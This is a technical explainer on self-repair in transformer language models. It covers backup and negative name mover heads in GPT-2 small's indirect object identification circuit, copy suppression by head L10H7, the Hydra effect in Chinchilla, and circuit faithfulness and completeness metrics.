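Normalisation does not fully explain why a layer removes part of what the previous layer wrote. The model rescales the residual stream before each attention or MLP block reads it, so a block has no access to the length of the stream's vector. It might therefore write too much, and the next layer might remove some of the excess. However, Gemma 2 also normalises each block's output, which should make it easier to write the right amount, and the removal is stronger there than in the first Gemma. It also occurs in OLMo 2, which dropped the usual normalisation before each block. If overshooting were the only cause, the next layer should also scale back the earlier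 output evenly, and it doesn't.

MLPs seem to do most of the correcting. When Patrawala and colleagues analyzed MLP and attention blocks separately, they found that each MLP's output tended to oppose both the previous layer's MLP output and the attention output just before it. Attention outputs opposed the MLP outputs of earlier layers but correlated positively with the attention outputs of other layers. They give no percentage split. Attention in one layer therefore typically reinforces attention in another, whereas Janiak and colleagues found the opposite between L0H2 and layer 2.

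The erasing heads in GELU-4L acted two layers after the head that wrote the signal, so a measure of adjacent layers would miss them. GELU-4L has the same basic design as GPT-2, one of the two model families without the layer-wide pattern. The lack of that pattern in GPT-2 therefore does not mean that GPT-2 has no cleanup heads.

### Turning the earlier layer up and down

As with single heads, something further upstream could be driving two adjacent layers in opposite directions. To test this, Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of the first layer's output and watched the second layer. If **x** is the stream before the first layer and **a** is that layer's output, the second layer normally receives **x** + **a**. They gave it

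**x** + (1 + α)**a**

instead, for values of α between −1 and 1. At α = 1 the earlier output is twice its normal strength, and at α = −1 it is missing.

The second layer's output opposed **a** more strongly as the layer received more of **a**, and the relation was nearly linear. Since nothing else changed, the second layer must be responding to the first. The response weakened once α rose above 2, perhaps because the layer can correct only a limited amount.

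At α = −1, the second layer's output often had a positive similarity with the missing vector, especially in the early layers. A positive value means that the layer wrote some of the missing output itself, which is closer to what a backup does. If it had merely stopped opposing **a**, the similarity would be near zero. A stream without **a** never occurs in normal use, and Patrawala and colleagues caution that the compensation could come from some other self-repair mechanism.

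### Which parts of the output the next layer removes

A similarity of −0.2 could mean that the second layer shrinks everything the first one wrote by the same fraction, or that it removes some parts completely and leaves others alone. To find out which, Patrawala and colleagues computed the second layer's Jacobian, a matrix **J** such that a small change **Δ** in the layer's input changes its output by about **JΔ**.

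They were interested in how much of that response lies along **Δ** itself. Only the symmetric part of the matrix, ½(**J** + **J**ᵀ), affects this, so they found the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the symmetric part. When the earlier layer writes one unit along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the second layer writes another λ units along the same direction, and the stream ends up with

1 + λ.

This is the formula for the basic case of one later head, with λ in place of *a·c*. A value of −1 again means complete erasure, and 0 means the signal passes through unchanged. λ excludes anything the layer writes in other directions.

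For 50 pairs of adjacent layers that showed correction, Patrawala and colleagues picked the 50 eigenvectors that carried most of the earlier layer's output. The eigenvalues fell into two groups, a larger one centred near −1 and a smaller one near +0.5. So the second layer removes some of the strongest parts of the earlier output almost completely and amplifies others. For 50 pairs without correction, the eigenvalues had a single peak at 0.

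These results are limited because the 50 eigenvectors together cover only a little over 15% of the variance in the earlier layer's output, so the comparison leaves out most of that output. The Jacobian is also reliable only for small changes. It was off by about 5% when the researchers changed the earlier output by up to a tenth, and removing the output completely is a much larger change.

### The propose-and-reject reading

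Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several possible features and the next, after gathering more context, removes those that don't fit. In their example, for the token "202" at the end of "1,808,202", one layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million". The next layer can attend to the earlier digits and remove the two that are wrong.

This would explain why correction is selective, why numbers and punctuation get so much of it, and why it increases with more context. It would also explain the timing better than the idea that layers erase information to free up space. Space could be freed at any later point, after several layers had used the information, but when the very next layer erases it, no other layer can read it first. L0H2's output fits the free-space account reasonably well, because it stayed in the stream for all of layer 1.

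But this evidence is indirect, and Patrawala and colleagues say that they did not test the idea. They would need to decode the directions that the second layer removes and show that these represent wrong guesses. No one has done this for "202" or any other token. Until then, the same eigenvalues would also fit a first layer that writes some correct features too strongly and a second layer that reduces them.

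### What a negative cosine leaves open about individual heads

A layer's output is the sum of its components' outputs, so its overall direction is weak evidence of what any one component does. If an MLP removes 50% of the previous layer's output and an attention head in the same layer adds back 30%, the layer removes 20%. The cosine between the two layers' outputs is then negative, even though the head is an amplification head. Because MLPs seem to do most of the correcting, this could be common.

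A layer can remove most of what the layer before it wrote and still amplify the small part that favours the right answer, which is consistent with the eigenvalues near +0.5. To measure the effect on the answer, a researcher has to project the outputs onto the direction that separates the right token from the wrong one.

The scaling experiment shows that one layer responds to another, but not which head or neuron responds. Identifying it would take the test that Janiak and colleagues ran, which removes the writer's output from the values of one later head at a time.

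Similar cautions apply to comparisons with the residual stream as a whole. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the stream so far, using Llama 3.1 70B and ten maths questions. After a short positive phase near the start, most layers in the first half had negative similarities, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasing. The sign switched abruptly around the middle, and later layers mostly strengthened what was already there. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found the same sequence in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In all but one of their measurements, the switch came between 56% and 75% of the way through the network.

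Strengthening in the later layers fits the idea that amplification heads sit near the end of a model, but it is weak evidence for any particular head. Csordás and colleagues note two problems with reading the sign of the cosine as erasing or strengthening. Models probably store many features in overlapping directions, so a layer that writes one feature may appear to erase or strengthen another. And if a layer writes something entirely new while strengthening something old, the cosine shows only the strengthening.

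### Recovery from corrupted inputs

Models can also recover from damage to the prompt rather than to the network itself. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) asked how they do this and whether particular heads do the repair. Their main test model was a small transformer with eight attention heads in each of its ten layers and no MLPs. They trained it to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, using only intact examples. Then they overwrote some of the numbers and checked whether the model still predicted the right continuation.

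To see where the corruption mattered, researchers ran the model on a corrupted sequence and patched in activations from the intact one. In the first layer, patching a corrupted position changed the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as patching an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching the uncorrupted positions had a larger effect, and by the end of the model almost the whole effect was at the final position. Five pretrained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed the same shift, at depths that varied with the task.

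In the small model, Garg and Beck then disabled four, six or all eight heads in one layer at a time by making each of those heads attend equally to every position up to the current one. The table shows accuracy, averaged over the ten layers, when zeros replaced some of the numbers.

| Numbers replaced | No heads disabled | 4 of 8 disabled | 6 of 8 disabled | All 8 disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
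| 10% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| 30% | 67.0% | 68.3% | 65.3% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 22.6% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

Disabling heads made little difference. At 10% corruption, accuracy averaged over the ten layers stayed at 95%. This average could in principle hide a layer that matters, but that is unlikely here. If the model needed one of the layers, disabling all of that layer's heads would reduce accuracy in its runs to about zero and the average to about 85%.

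Garg and Beck conclude that repair does not depend on any particular group of heads within a layer, and that it draws on what has accumulated in the residual stream. Their ablation supports the first claim better than the second. They disabled heads in only one layer at a time, so heads in other layers may have done the repair instead. A head with uniform attention also still passes on an average of what it reads. They did not repeat the ablation on the pretrained models.

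The heads may not need to repair anything here. A sequence with a tenth of its numbers missing still contains plenty of evidence for the rule, and the model may use the numbers that are left. Garg and Beck's measurements at the final position fit this. When the model got the answer right, the cosine similarity between its residual stream there and the one from the intact sequence stayed at about 0.95 in every layer. When it got the answer wrong, the similarity had fallen to about 0.40 by the last layer. If later heads had been repairing the final position in the successful runs, the similarity should have dropped first and then recovered.

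## Knocking out the main heads of a known circuit

Wang and colleagues found backup heads while checking their own work. They were tracing how GPT-2 small completes IOI sentences and had identified three attention heads that copy the right name to the output. To make sure there were no others, they removed all three, and the model still chose the right name almost as strongly as before.

### How GPT-2 small finds the right name

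The test sentences came from 15 templates, filled in with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The average logit difference was 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

One way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified a circuit, a subset of the model's components, that does roughly this. It has 26 attention heads.

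In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", duplicate token heads at the second "John" attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where. A second group of heads produces the same signal by a longer route. Four S-inhibition heads (the S stands for the subject of the sentence) carry the signal to the final "to". There it enters the queries of the name mover heads and steers their attention away from "John" and towards "Mary". The name movers then copy the name they attend to.

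The three name movers are L9H9, L9H6 and L10H0. The researchers identified them by path patching, as the heads with the largest positive direct effects on the logit difference. On average, 59% of their attention went to the correct name. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers passed the model's early representations of names through each head's OV matrix and looked for the same name among the five highest-scoring tokens. It appeared there more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

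Two other heads, the negative name movers L10H7 and L11H10, also attend to names but lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that this makes the model's predictions less confident, which reduces the training loss when they are wrong.

### Removing all three name movers

To knock out a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its mean output over sentences with three different names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". A mean over the original sentences would have kept some information that helps with the task, because each of them repeats a name.

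Ablating all three name movers in this way reduced the logit difference by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4. Gong and colleagues later measured an 11% drop in their own setup, which is still small given that these are the three heads that contribute most to the answer.

The researchers ran path patching again, with the name movers still ablated, to find out what was making up for the loss. They measured each remaining head's direct effect to see which ones now supported the right name.

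In this second run, some heads that had slightly favoured the right name before the knockout became the main contributors. The negative name movers pushed against the right name less, and L10H7 began to favour it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) later explained that the negative heads push against the right name less because they attend to it less once the name movers are gone.

The two rows that were hard to tell apart in the earlier worked example's table both occur in this experiment. Some heads add support that was mostly absent before, and others stop taking support away. Wang and colleagues do not break down how much each effect contributed to the recovery, so we can infer little from the 5% figure alone about how much the backup heads do.

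### The eight backup heads

Wang and colleagues classed eight heads as "backup name mover heads", a selection they call arbitrary in an appendix. They kept the heads that had a direct effect of more than 2% on the logit difference after the knockout and did not already belong to another class. The second condition excluded some S-inhibition heads that also favoured the right name after the knockout.

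The researchers then looked at what the eight heads do in the intact model. For each head, the last column of this table lists the ablated name movers in earlier layers, since a head can respond only to those.

| Backup head | Behaviour before the knockout | Name movers it can respond to |
|---|---|---|
| L9H0 | Like a name mover | None |
| L10H1, L10H6, L10H10 | Like a name mover | L9H6, L9H9 |
| L10H2 | Attends equally to both names and copies both | L9H6, L9H9 |
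| L11H9 | Attends equally to both names and copies both | All three |
| L11H2 | Attends mostly to the subject's first mention and copies it | All three |
| L9H7 | Attends to the subject's second mention | None |

Only four of the eight heads resemble name movers. A head that copies both names equally does not change the logit difference. L11H2 mostly copies the subject, which is the wrong answer, so it should lower the logit difference in the intact model. It made the list because it raised the logit difference after the knockout. At least part of the rise in its contribution therefore probably came from the head no longer lowering the logit difference, which is not backup behaviour by the definitions used here.

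L9H0 and L9H7 are in the same layer as the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 and one layer before L10H0, so ablating the name movers cannot change what L9H0 and L9H7 read or write. Ahmad and colleagues excluded both heads from their own tests on this circuit because intervening on L9H6 and L9H9 could not affect them. The two heads' measured effects can still shift a little, because later MLPs may treat their output differently and the final rescaling may magnify it. But L9H0 is better described as a weak name mover that was already active before the ablation than as a backup head.

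In the main text, the paper describes L9H7 as copying the subject's second mention, but in the appendix it describes the head as writing negatively, which would lower the wrong name's score and so help. The second description fits better. L9H7 favoured the right name after the knockout, and its output cannot have changed, so it must have done much the same before.

The backup heads still matter once the name movers are gone. Wang and colleagues tested this with every head outside the circuit ablated. Without the three name movers, the circuit still had a logit difference of 2.11. They then removed six of the backup heads one after another, and the logit difference fell to 0.81. The largest single drop, 0.42, came from removing L11H2. In a similar test, the other two backup heads, L9H0 and L11H9, each changed the logit difference by only 0.04.

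On repeated sequences of random tokens, most of the name movers and backup heads also directly affected the score of the token that came next. "Backup" therefore describes what a head does on IOI sentences, and the same head may be part of how the model normally processes other text.

### What the selection rule builds in

Ahmad and colleagues point out that researchers have found several kinds of self-repair in the same way, by ablating first and then sorting components by what moved. This is a reasonable way to find candidates, but it can't explain why they moved. A head could have a large direct effect after a knockout for any of these reasons:

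- It started to support the right answer when the name movers' signal disappeared.
- It had been opposing the right answer and stopped.
- It was supporting the right answer all along, and nothing about it changed.
- Its output stayed the same, but the final rescaling gave it more weight.

The 2% threshold doesn't separate these, because it applies to a head's effect after the knockout. A head could therefore qualify without its effect rising, which is how two heads from layer 9 could end up on the list.

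It also matters that the list leaves out heads that already had a role. L10H7 went from opposing the right name to favouring it, one of the most striking changes in the experiment, but it was already a negative name mover and so could not also be counted as a backup. The list therefore contains the heads that look most like replacements and omits the clearest case of a head that had opposed the right name. Someone who read only the list would think that the model had switched to a spare set of name movers.

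Gong and colleagues looked for backup heads in the intact model, selecting heads that attend to the right name and have weights that copy names, but contribute little to the output. They found five, only three of which were among the original eight. This partial overlap suggests that the original list is not just a product of the knockout, but that which heads are included depends heavily on the search method.

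Many heads may be able to copy names, and a knockout would then identify only those that noticeably affect the model's output on one kind of sentence. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, scored heads by whether their OV matrices turn a token into a related one, such as a country into its capital or a name into itself. Removing 133 heads with the highest name-copying scores from GPT-2 xl, the largest GPT-2 model, reduced accuracy on a simple name-copying task from 76% to zero. Removing 133 random heads left it at 65%.

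### A faithful circuit can still be incomplete

Backup heads also make it harder to tell when an explanation of a model is finished. The usual test is faithfulness, or whether the circuit performs as well as the whole model. To measure it, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside their circuit. The logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56.

That 87% depends a good deal on the method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small variations. The score fell when they took replacement outputs from individual prompts instead of an average, and when they ablated heads at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit. It rose when they ablated individual connections between components instead of whole heads. The version that best matched the original hypothesis had a median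 score well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Even under the original method, scores varied widely between prompts, and some reached tens of thousands of percent.

But even a perfectly stable measure of faithfulness would still fail to detect backup heads. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that had no backup heads and no negative name movers. The simpler circuit scored slightly better, coming within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while theirs was 0.46 away. Backup heads contribute little while the name movers are working, so leaving them out of a circuit does little to reduce its faithfulness.

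The paper illustrates the problem with a hypothetical model that contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, running in parallel. The model gives the right answer if either circuit works. A researcher who finds only C₁ has a perfectly faithful explanation, since C₁ alone does everything the model does. But if the researcher removes C₁ from both the explanation and the model, the explanation has nothing left, while the model still answers correctly through C₂.

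Wang and colleagues turned this into a second criterion, completeness. Let M be the model, C the proposed circuit, and F the average logit difference. For any set K of heads in the circuit, one removes K from both and compares what remains:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

If the circuit is complete, this gap is small for every K. Faithfulness is the special case in which K is empty. In the IOI task, the natural choice for K is the three name movers. Without them, the full model still reaches about 3.4, but the simpler circuit has no heads left to copy a name, so its gap should be large.

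A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K, too many to test, so the researchers sampled them in three ways. Two of these, random sets and whole classes of heads such as all the name movers, gave small gaps for the circuit with backups. The simpler circuit did much worse on these tests, which is the main evidence that the backup heads belong in the explanation.

The third method was a greedy search for the worst case. At each step the search drew ten heads at random from the circuit and added to K whichever one widened the gap most. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. (The faithfulness score is also 87%, by coincidence.) So removing some sets of heads affects the circuit and the model so differently that the gap is almost as large as the effect the circuit is supposed to explain.

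The sets that the search found are hard to interpret. One contained two name movers and three heads from the part of the circuit that detects the repeated name. The simpler circuit had worst-case gaps of a similar size, so adding the eight backups and two negative heads fixed the obvious failures but not the worst ones. Greedy search looks for extreme cases, and a gap of 3.09 is far from typical. Still, it suggests that GPT-2 small has more ways to compensate than the eight backup heads, which measuring faithfulness could not have revealed.

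### Why would a model have backups at all?

Wang and colleagues hypothesized that dropout caused the compensation, because it rewards a network during training for working without any one of its parts, and backup heads would be one way to do this. They said more work was needed on where the compensation comes from and whether it occurs in other tasks. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, since McGrath and colleagues later found compensation in models trained without it.

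The indirect object identification task itself doesn't seem to require backup heads. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a stripped-down version of it. Each prompt was a start marker, two names, a repeat of one of them and an end marker, and the model had to give the name that appeared only once. A model with one layer and one head learned to narrow the answer to the two names in the prompt, but could not choose between them. With two heads, the model solved the task perfectly.

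The two heads divide the work in a simple way. The first mostly adds the vectors for both names. The second mostly adds the right name and subtracts the wrong one. The sum is approximately

(right + wrong) + (right − wrong) = 2 × right,

so the wrong name cancels out. The second head is somewhat like a negative name mover, except that it lowers the wrong name's score instead of the right one's.

This task is much easier than GPT-2 small's. It had only six names and 60 possible prompts, and every training batch contained all 60, so the model never had to handle a new one. The model also had nothing else to learn, whereas GPT-2 small learned to predict ordinary text, where its name-copying heads are useful in many other situations. Several of those heads may overlap on IOI sentences only because each is needed elsewhere. If so, GPT-2 small may never have learned backup as such, and its apparent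 spare heads would be a side effect of heads having related functions.

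## How a suppressing head produces apparent repair

When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers from GPT-2 small, L10H7 went from opposing the right name to favouring it. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues traced this change to the head's main function in all kinds of text, which is to lower the score of a word that the model is about to repeat from earlier in the passage. When the name movers stop copying the right name, L10H7 has less to suppress. The right name then regains some of its lead, even though no other head has taken over the copying.

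### Predict, attend, suppress

The paper's main example is the prompt "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". At "and", components in earlier layers copy "love" from the prompt by writing a vector that raises the score of "love". L10H7 attends from "and" back to "love" and writes a vector that lowers that score, which leaves more probability for "war".

The head computes its query from the residual stream at "and", which already contains the direction that raises the score of "love". The QK matrix matches this direction with the key at "love". The OV matrix then turns the vector at "love" into one that lowers the score of "love".

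Ordinary web text has many such cases. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the model tends to predict a second "Adobe", and L10H7 shifts the prediction towards the correct word, "passwords". The researchers sampled from the 5% of completions that the head affected most, which accounted for half of its benefit to the model. In 80% of the sample, L10H7 attended to an earlier token that was among the model's top ten predictions and lowered that token's score.

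L10H7 suppresses predictions of words that appeared earlier in the prompt, whether or not they are correct. In the IOI task, the right answer, "Mary", is one of those words, so L10H7 suppresses it too, though not strongly enough to change the model's choice. A head that helps on most text can therefore appear harmful on a narrow task.

### Testing each step in the weights

To test the OV matrix, the researchers took each token in the vocabulary, assumed that L10H7 attended only to that token, and calculated how the head would change the score of every token. In 84.7% of cases, the attended token was among the ten whose scores fell most. By chance this would happen about 0.02% of the time, since GPT-2 small's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

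Results on real text were similar. In 78% of cases where L10H7 gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most. When the token was in the top ten but not first, the most suppressed token was usually closely related to it, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons".

The test of the QK matrix used a query built from the output vector of a single token, as if the model were predicting only that token. Among the keys of all tokens, the best match for this query was the token's own key in 95.7% of cases. The match was much weaker when the query represented an input token instead of a predicted one. This is evidence against the possibility that L10H7 simply looks for earlier copies of the current token, which could have produced the same result because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score output tokens.

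### How much of the head's effect this explains

The researchers then removed everything L10H7 does except copy suppression. The head adds together vectors from earlier tokens. They kept the vectors from the 5% of those tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the others with averages. They then reduced each kept vector to the part that lowers the score of the token it came from.

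They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. The explained share is

1 − (divergence with only copy suppression left) / (divergence with the head's direct effect mean-ablated).

On OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data, this came to 76.9%.

Many other heads in the last three layers also scored above 50% on the same test, although L10H7 scored highest, so a high score is not specific to copy suppression. The result also depends on the measure. The stripped-down head kept 82% of L10H7's average effect on the model's prediction error, but only 45% when the researchers measured the size of each change and ignored whether it raised or lowered the error.

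The test is also lenient about attention because it keeps the head's real attention weights for strongly predicted tokens without examining what produced them. In a stricter version, the researchers recalculated the weights using only the directions of the predicted tokens, and the explained share fell to 25%. It rose to 61% when they included related words and fitted two extra parameters for every token in the vocabulary. These results leave a fairly complete account of what L10H7 writes, but not of when or how strongly it acts.

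### Why the answer recovers

In the IOI task, the name movers write "Mary" at the final position, which makes L10H7 attend to "Mary". To test this, the researchers replaced only the negative heads' input from the name movers, using activations from prompts with unrelated names. The gap between attention to "Mary" and to the first "John" shrank to 0.08 for L10H7 and to 0.0006 for L11H10, the other negative name mover.

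A simple calculation shows what this does to the logit difference. Suppose L10H7 lowers a name's score by *k* for each unit of attention it gives that name. Its contribution to the logit difference is then

−*k* · (attention to "Mary" − attention to "John").

Let *k* be 3. If L10H7 gives "Mary" 0.6 of its attention and "John" 0.1, it contributes −1.5 to the logit difference. If it gives each name 0.3 after the name movers are removed, it contributes 0. The logit difference recovers by 1.5 even though L10H7 adds no support for "Mary".

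In this example the head still suppresses both names. The score of "Mary" rises by 0.9 and the score of "John" falls by 0.6, so part of the recovery comes from extra suppression of the wrong name. The published attention figures give only the gap between the two names, so they do not show how much of the real recovery comes from each change.

Equal attention to the two names can only bring the head's contribution back to zero, but L10H7 went further and began to favour "Mary". On this account, the head must then have attended more to "John" than to "Mary". The part of the change beyond zero is new help for the right answer, even though the head is still suppressing.

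L10H7 fits the definition of a cleanup head, but it reads the writer's signal through its queries, whereas the erasing heads in GELU-4L read it through their values. The vector L10H7 subtracts comes from the earlier mention of the name. If a researcher used Janiak and colleagues' method of holding attention fixed, the measurements would no longer show L10H7's repair.

### The 39% share

The researchers compared the negative heads with the other components that respond to ablating the name movers. They measured each later component's contribution to the logit difference before and after the ablation, and calculated its share of the self-repair by dividing the change in its contribution by the total change across all later components. The negative heads L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

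The other 61% includes the effects of MLPs as well as backup heads, and it is a net figure, so components that moved the other way reduce it. It is also unclear which heads the researchers removed. The paper's text describes ablating all three name movers, but the caption of the chart that the 39% comes from mentions only those in layer 9, and the chart shows the third, L10H0, among the heads that respond. If L10H0 was still active, this knockout was milder than Wang and colleagues', and some of the "repair" came from a name mover.

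L10H7 also affects the other negative head, L11H10. Once L10H7 has suppressed a prediction, L11H10 has less left to suppress, so removing L10H7 makes L11H10 suppress more. In that sense, L11H10 acts as a backup for L10H7. Ahmad and colleagues later found that L11H10 responds to the name movers largely through L10H7.

### Backup heads copy more

Negative heads and backup heads both raise the logit difference after the name movers are knocked out. While the name movers are predicting "Mary", a negative head attends more to "Mary" and lowers the logit for that name, so removing the name movers makes the negative head suppress "Mary" less. A backup head raises the logit of the name it attends to, but it attends less to "Mary" while the name movers are active, so removing them makes it copy "Mary" more.

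The evidence for the attention part of this contrast comes from the weights. The researchers calculated how a name mover's output would affect a later head's attention to each of 141 names, then ranked the copied name among them. Rank 1 means that the output directs the later head's attention most strongly toward the copied name, and rank 141 means that it directs attention away from that name more than from any other. The table gives the median rank for each later head, or the range of medians across the name movers that precede it, from the 2024 published version of *Copy Suppression*.

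| Later head | Type | Median rank of the copied name |
|---|---|---|
| L10H7, L11H10 | Negative | 1 |
| L11H2 | Backup | 141 |
| L10H2 | Backup | 138–139 |
| L10H10 | Backup | 136–138 |
| L10H6 | Backup | 114–134 |
| L10H1 | Backup | 86–128 |
| L11H9 | Backup | 39–116 |

The negative heads fit the description perfectly, and most of the backup heads fit it well. L10H1 and L11H9 are less clear cases, since a head with no preference would have a median rank of about 71.

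According to this account, the name movers normally inhibit the backup heads by directing those heads' attention elsewhere. Removing the name movers ends this inhibition, but the backup heads then add support for the right name that was mostly absent before. L11H2 mostly copies "John" in the intact model, so moving its attention to "Mary" may both end its support for the wrong name and add support for the right one. Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that backup heads, too, were already opposing the name movers' signal before the name movers were removed.

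Negative heads and backup heads also seem to respond to different parts of the name movers' output. When the researchers added more of the "Mary" output direction to the negative heads' queries, those heads attended more to "Mary". Adding it to the backup heads' queries did not reliably make them attend less to "Mary", and removing it hardly changed what most of them contributed. Backup heads must therefore rely on something else in the name movers' output, which nobody has identified. Even for L10H7, the rest of that output mattered slightly more than the "Mary" direction.

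### Release and backup in other models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the two kinds of response separately in larger models. In GPT-2 XL, they removed the ten heads that contributed most to the right name in the IOI task. The rest of the model made up 0.97 logits of the resulting drop. Suppressing heads supplied 0.32 of this by suppressing less, other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51, and the final rescaling supplied the rest.

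Suppressing heads can restore no more than they removed in the intact model just by stopping. In GPT-2 XL, they reduced the correct name's lead by 0.41 logits, so stopping could restore at most 0.41 logits. Models with weaker suppression can therefore recover less this way.

Gupta and colleagues then removed about 0.8 logits of support for the right name from each of six Pythia models. The table gives the changes in logits and leaves out the smaller contributions of MLPs and rescaling.

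| Pythia model | Support removed | Released suppression | Change in other heads | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models recovered completely, and their logit difference rose slightly. Only the 410M model recovered mainly by releasing suppression. The 1B and 1.4B models released essentially none, and other heads made up the loss. In the three largest models, neither the release of suppression nor the other heads restored much.

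These figures may understate release in the larger models, because Gupta and colleagues counted only two suppressing heads in each. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy-suppression heads in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and suggested that larger models spread copy suppression over more heads. Any suppressing head beyond those two would count among the "other heads", and its release would look like backup.

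A further experiment supports the distinction between the two responses. Gupta and colleagues left the retrieval heads (their term for heads that find and copy the right name) in place, but hid their output from selected later heads. The suppressing heads then suppressed less, as expected if they respond directly to the copied name. The backup heads' contribution stayed about the same or fell slightly, instead of rising to compensate. Backup in Pythia therefore seems to depend on wider changes in the model, whereas the weights of GPT-2 small suggest a direct link from the name movers.

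### What suppression may be for

McDougall and colleagues offer three explanations for why models develop these heads, and call all of them speculative.

One possible explanation for suppression is that it prevents overconfidence. Once a model is nearly certain of a word, raising that word's score further reduces the loss only slightly if the word is right, but increases it a lot if the word is wrong. In GPT-2 small, L10H7 makes predictions less certain and reduces overconfidence more than other heads do. But this could be a side effect of suppressing words for some other reason.

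The second explanation is that suppression corrects indiscriminate copying. A word that has appeared once is more likely to appear again, so early heads may learn to copy words too readily, as in the "love" example. The third is that suppression counteracts a tendency to predict the current token again, which arises in models that use one matrix for both input and output. This cannot fully explain copy suppression, because Pythia models use separate matrices and still have copy-suppression heads, though weaker ones.

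Some of the evidence fits all three explanations. For example, L10H7 mostly does not suppress function words, as all three predict. The head helps on average, since removing its direct effect raises the model's prediction error, but it harms almost as many completions as it helps.

If suppression develops to correct copying, copying should come first in training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found this order in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Early in training, all three went through a phase of preferring the repeated name, "John", to the right one. In the 160M model, this preference was strongest at step 2,000, when the model chose the right name only 32% of the time. By then, heads that copy "John" were already pushing the model toward the wrong name. The head that later suppresses "John" gave the second "John" less than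 1% of its attention at step 2,000, but 85% at step 3,000.

Dahiya and Blondin also transplanted the fully trained suppressing head into the early model and changed nothing else. This closed 35% to 68% of the gap between the early and final logit differences, depending on the model, so the head can correct much of the harm on its own.

However, this head behaves somewhat differently from L10H7. In the trained model, it still attends to "John" and lowers that name's score, although the model now predicts "Mary" and a copy-suppression head would attend to "Mary" instead. Dahiya and Blondin leave open why copying develops first. Suppression may become useful only once there is copying to correct, or the model may happen to learn the two in that order because of the training data. They propose changing how copying develops during training and checking whether suppression changes with it.

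## Removing layers and single heads across many prompts

The experiments on IOI sentences removed a few heads that researchers already understood. Two surveys measured how common compensation is more generally. McGrath and colleagues removed each layer of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model in turn, on prompts that test factual knowledge. Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from several open models on ordinary text. In both surveys, later parts of the model often made up for some of the loss. However, some of this compensation came from components that stopped suppressing the answer, and some occurred without any later component responding to the removal.

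### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues took 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. Each prompt names a subject and a relation, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and stops before the answer, "baseball". They tracked the logit of the model's top-ranked next token, relative to the average logit over the vocabulary.

They measured each layer's direct effect on this logit with direct logit attribution, and its total effect with resample ablation at the last token. Because single replacements gave noisy results, they averaged over 15 donor prompts.

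For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The two measures were also only weakly correlated outside the late layers, so removing an earlier layer with a large direct effect did not reliably do much damage.

McGrath and colleagues measured every later layer's direct effect again after removing a layer, to find which ones were compensating. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 support the top token much more strongly than before, while the direct effects of the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrows lost heads. They note that the model usually does not recover fully.

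In the intact model, many late MLP layers lower the top token's logit, and they lower it most when an attention layer has raised it a lot. McGrath and colleagues call this erasure, and it is the MLP counterpart of what a cleanup head does. After the ablation, these layers lowered the logit less.

### How much the later layers restore

McGrath and colleagues repeated the measurement for every layer and every prompt. For each ablation, they added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers and compared the sum with the direct effect of the removed layer.

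Early layers have almost no direct effect, but removing one does a lot of damage because much of the later computation builds on it. The last layers have few layers after them that could compensate. For the layers in between, the more a layer contributed directly, the more later layers made up for its loss. This relation was closest at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance.

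The 92% measures how predictable the compensation was, while the slope of the line gives its size. The slope was less than 1 in every layer after layer 13. In the middle layers, the later components together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing an attention layer that had added 2 to the top token's logit would typically lower that logit by only about 0.6.

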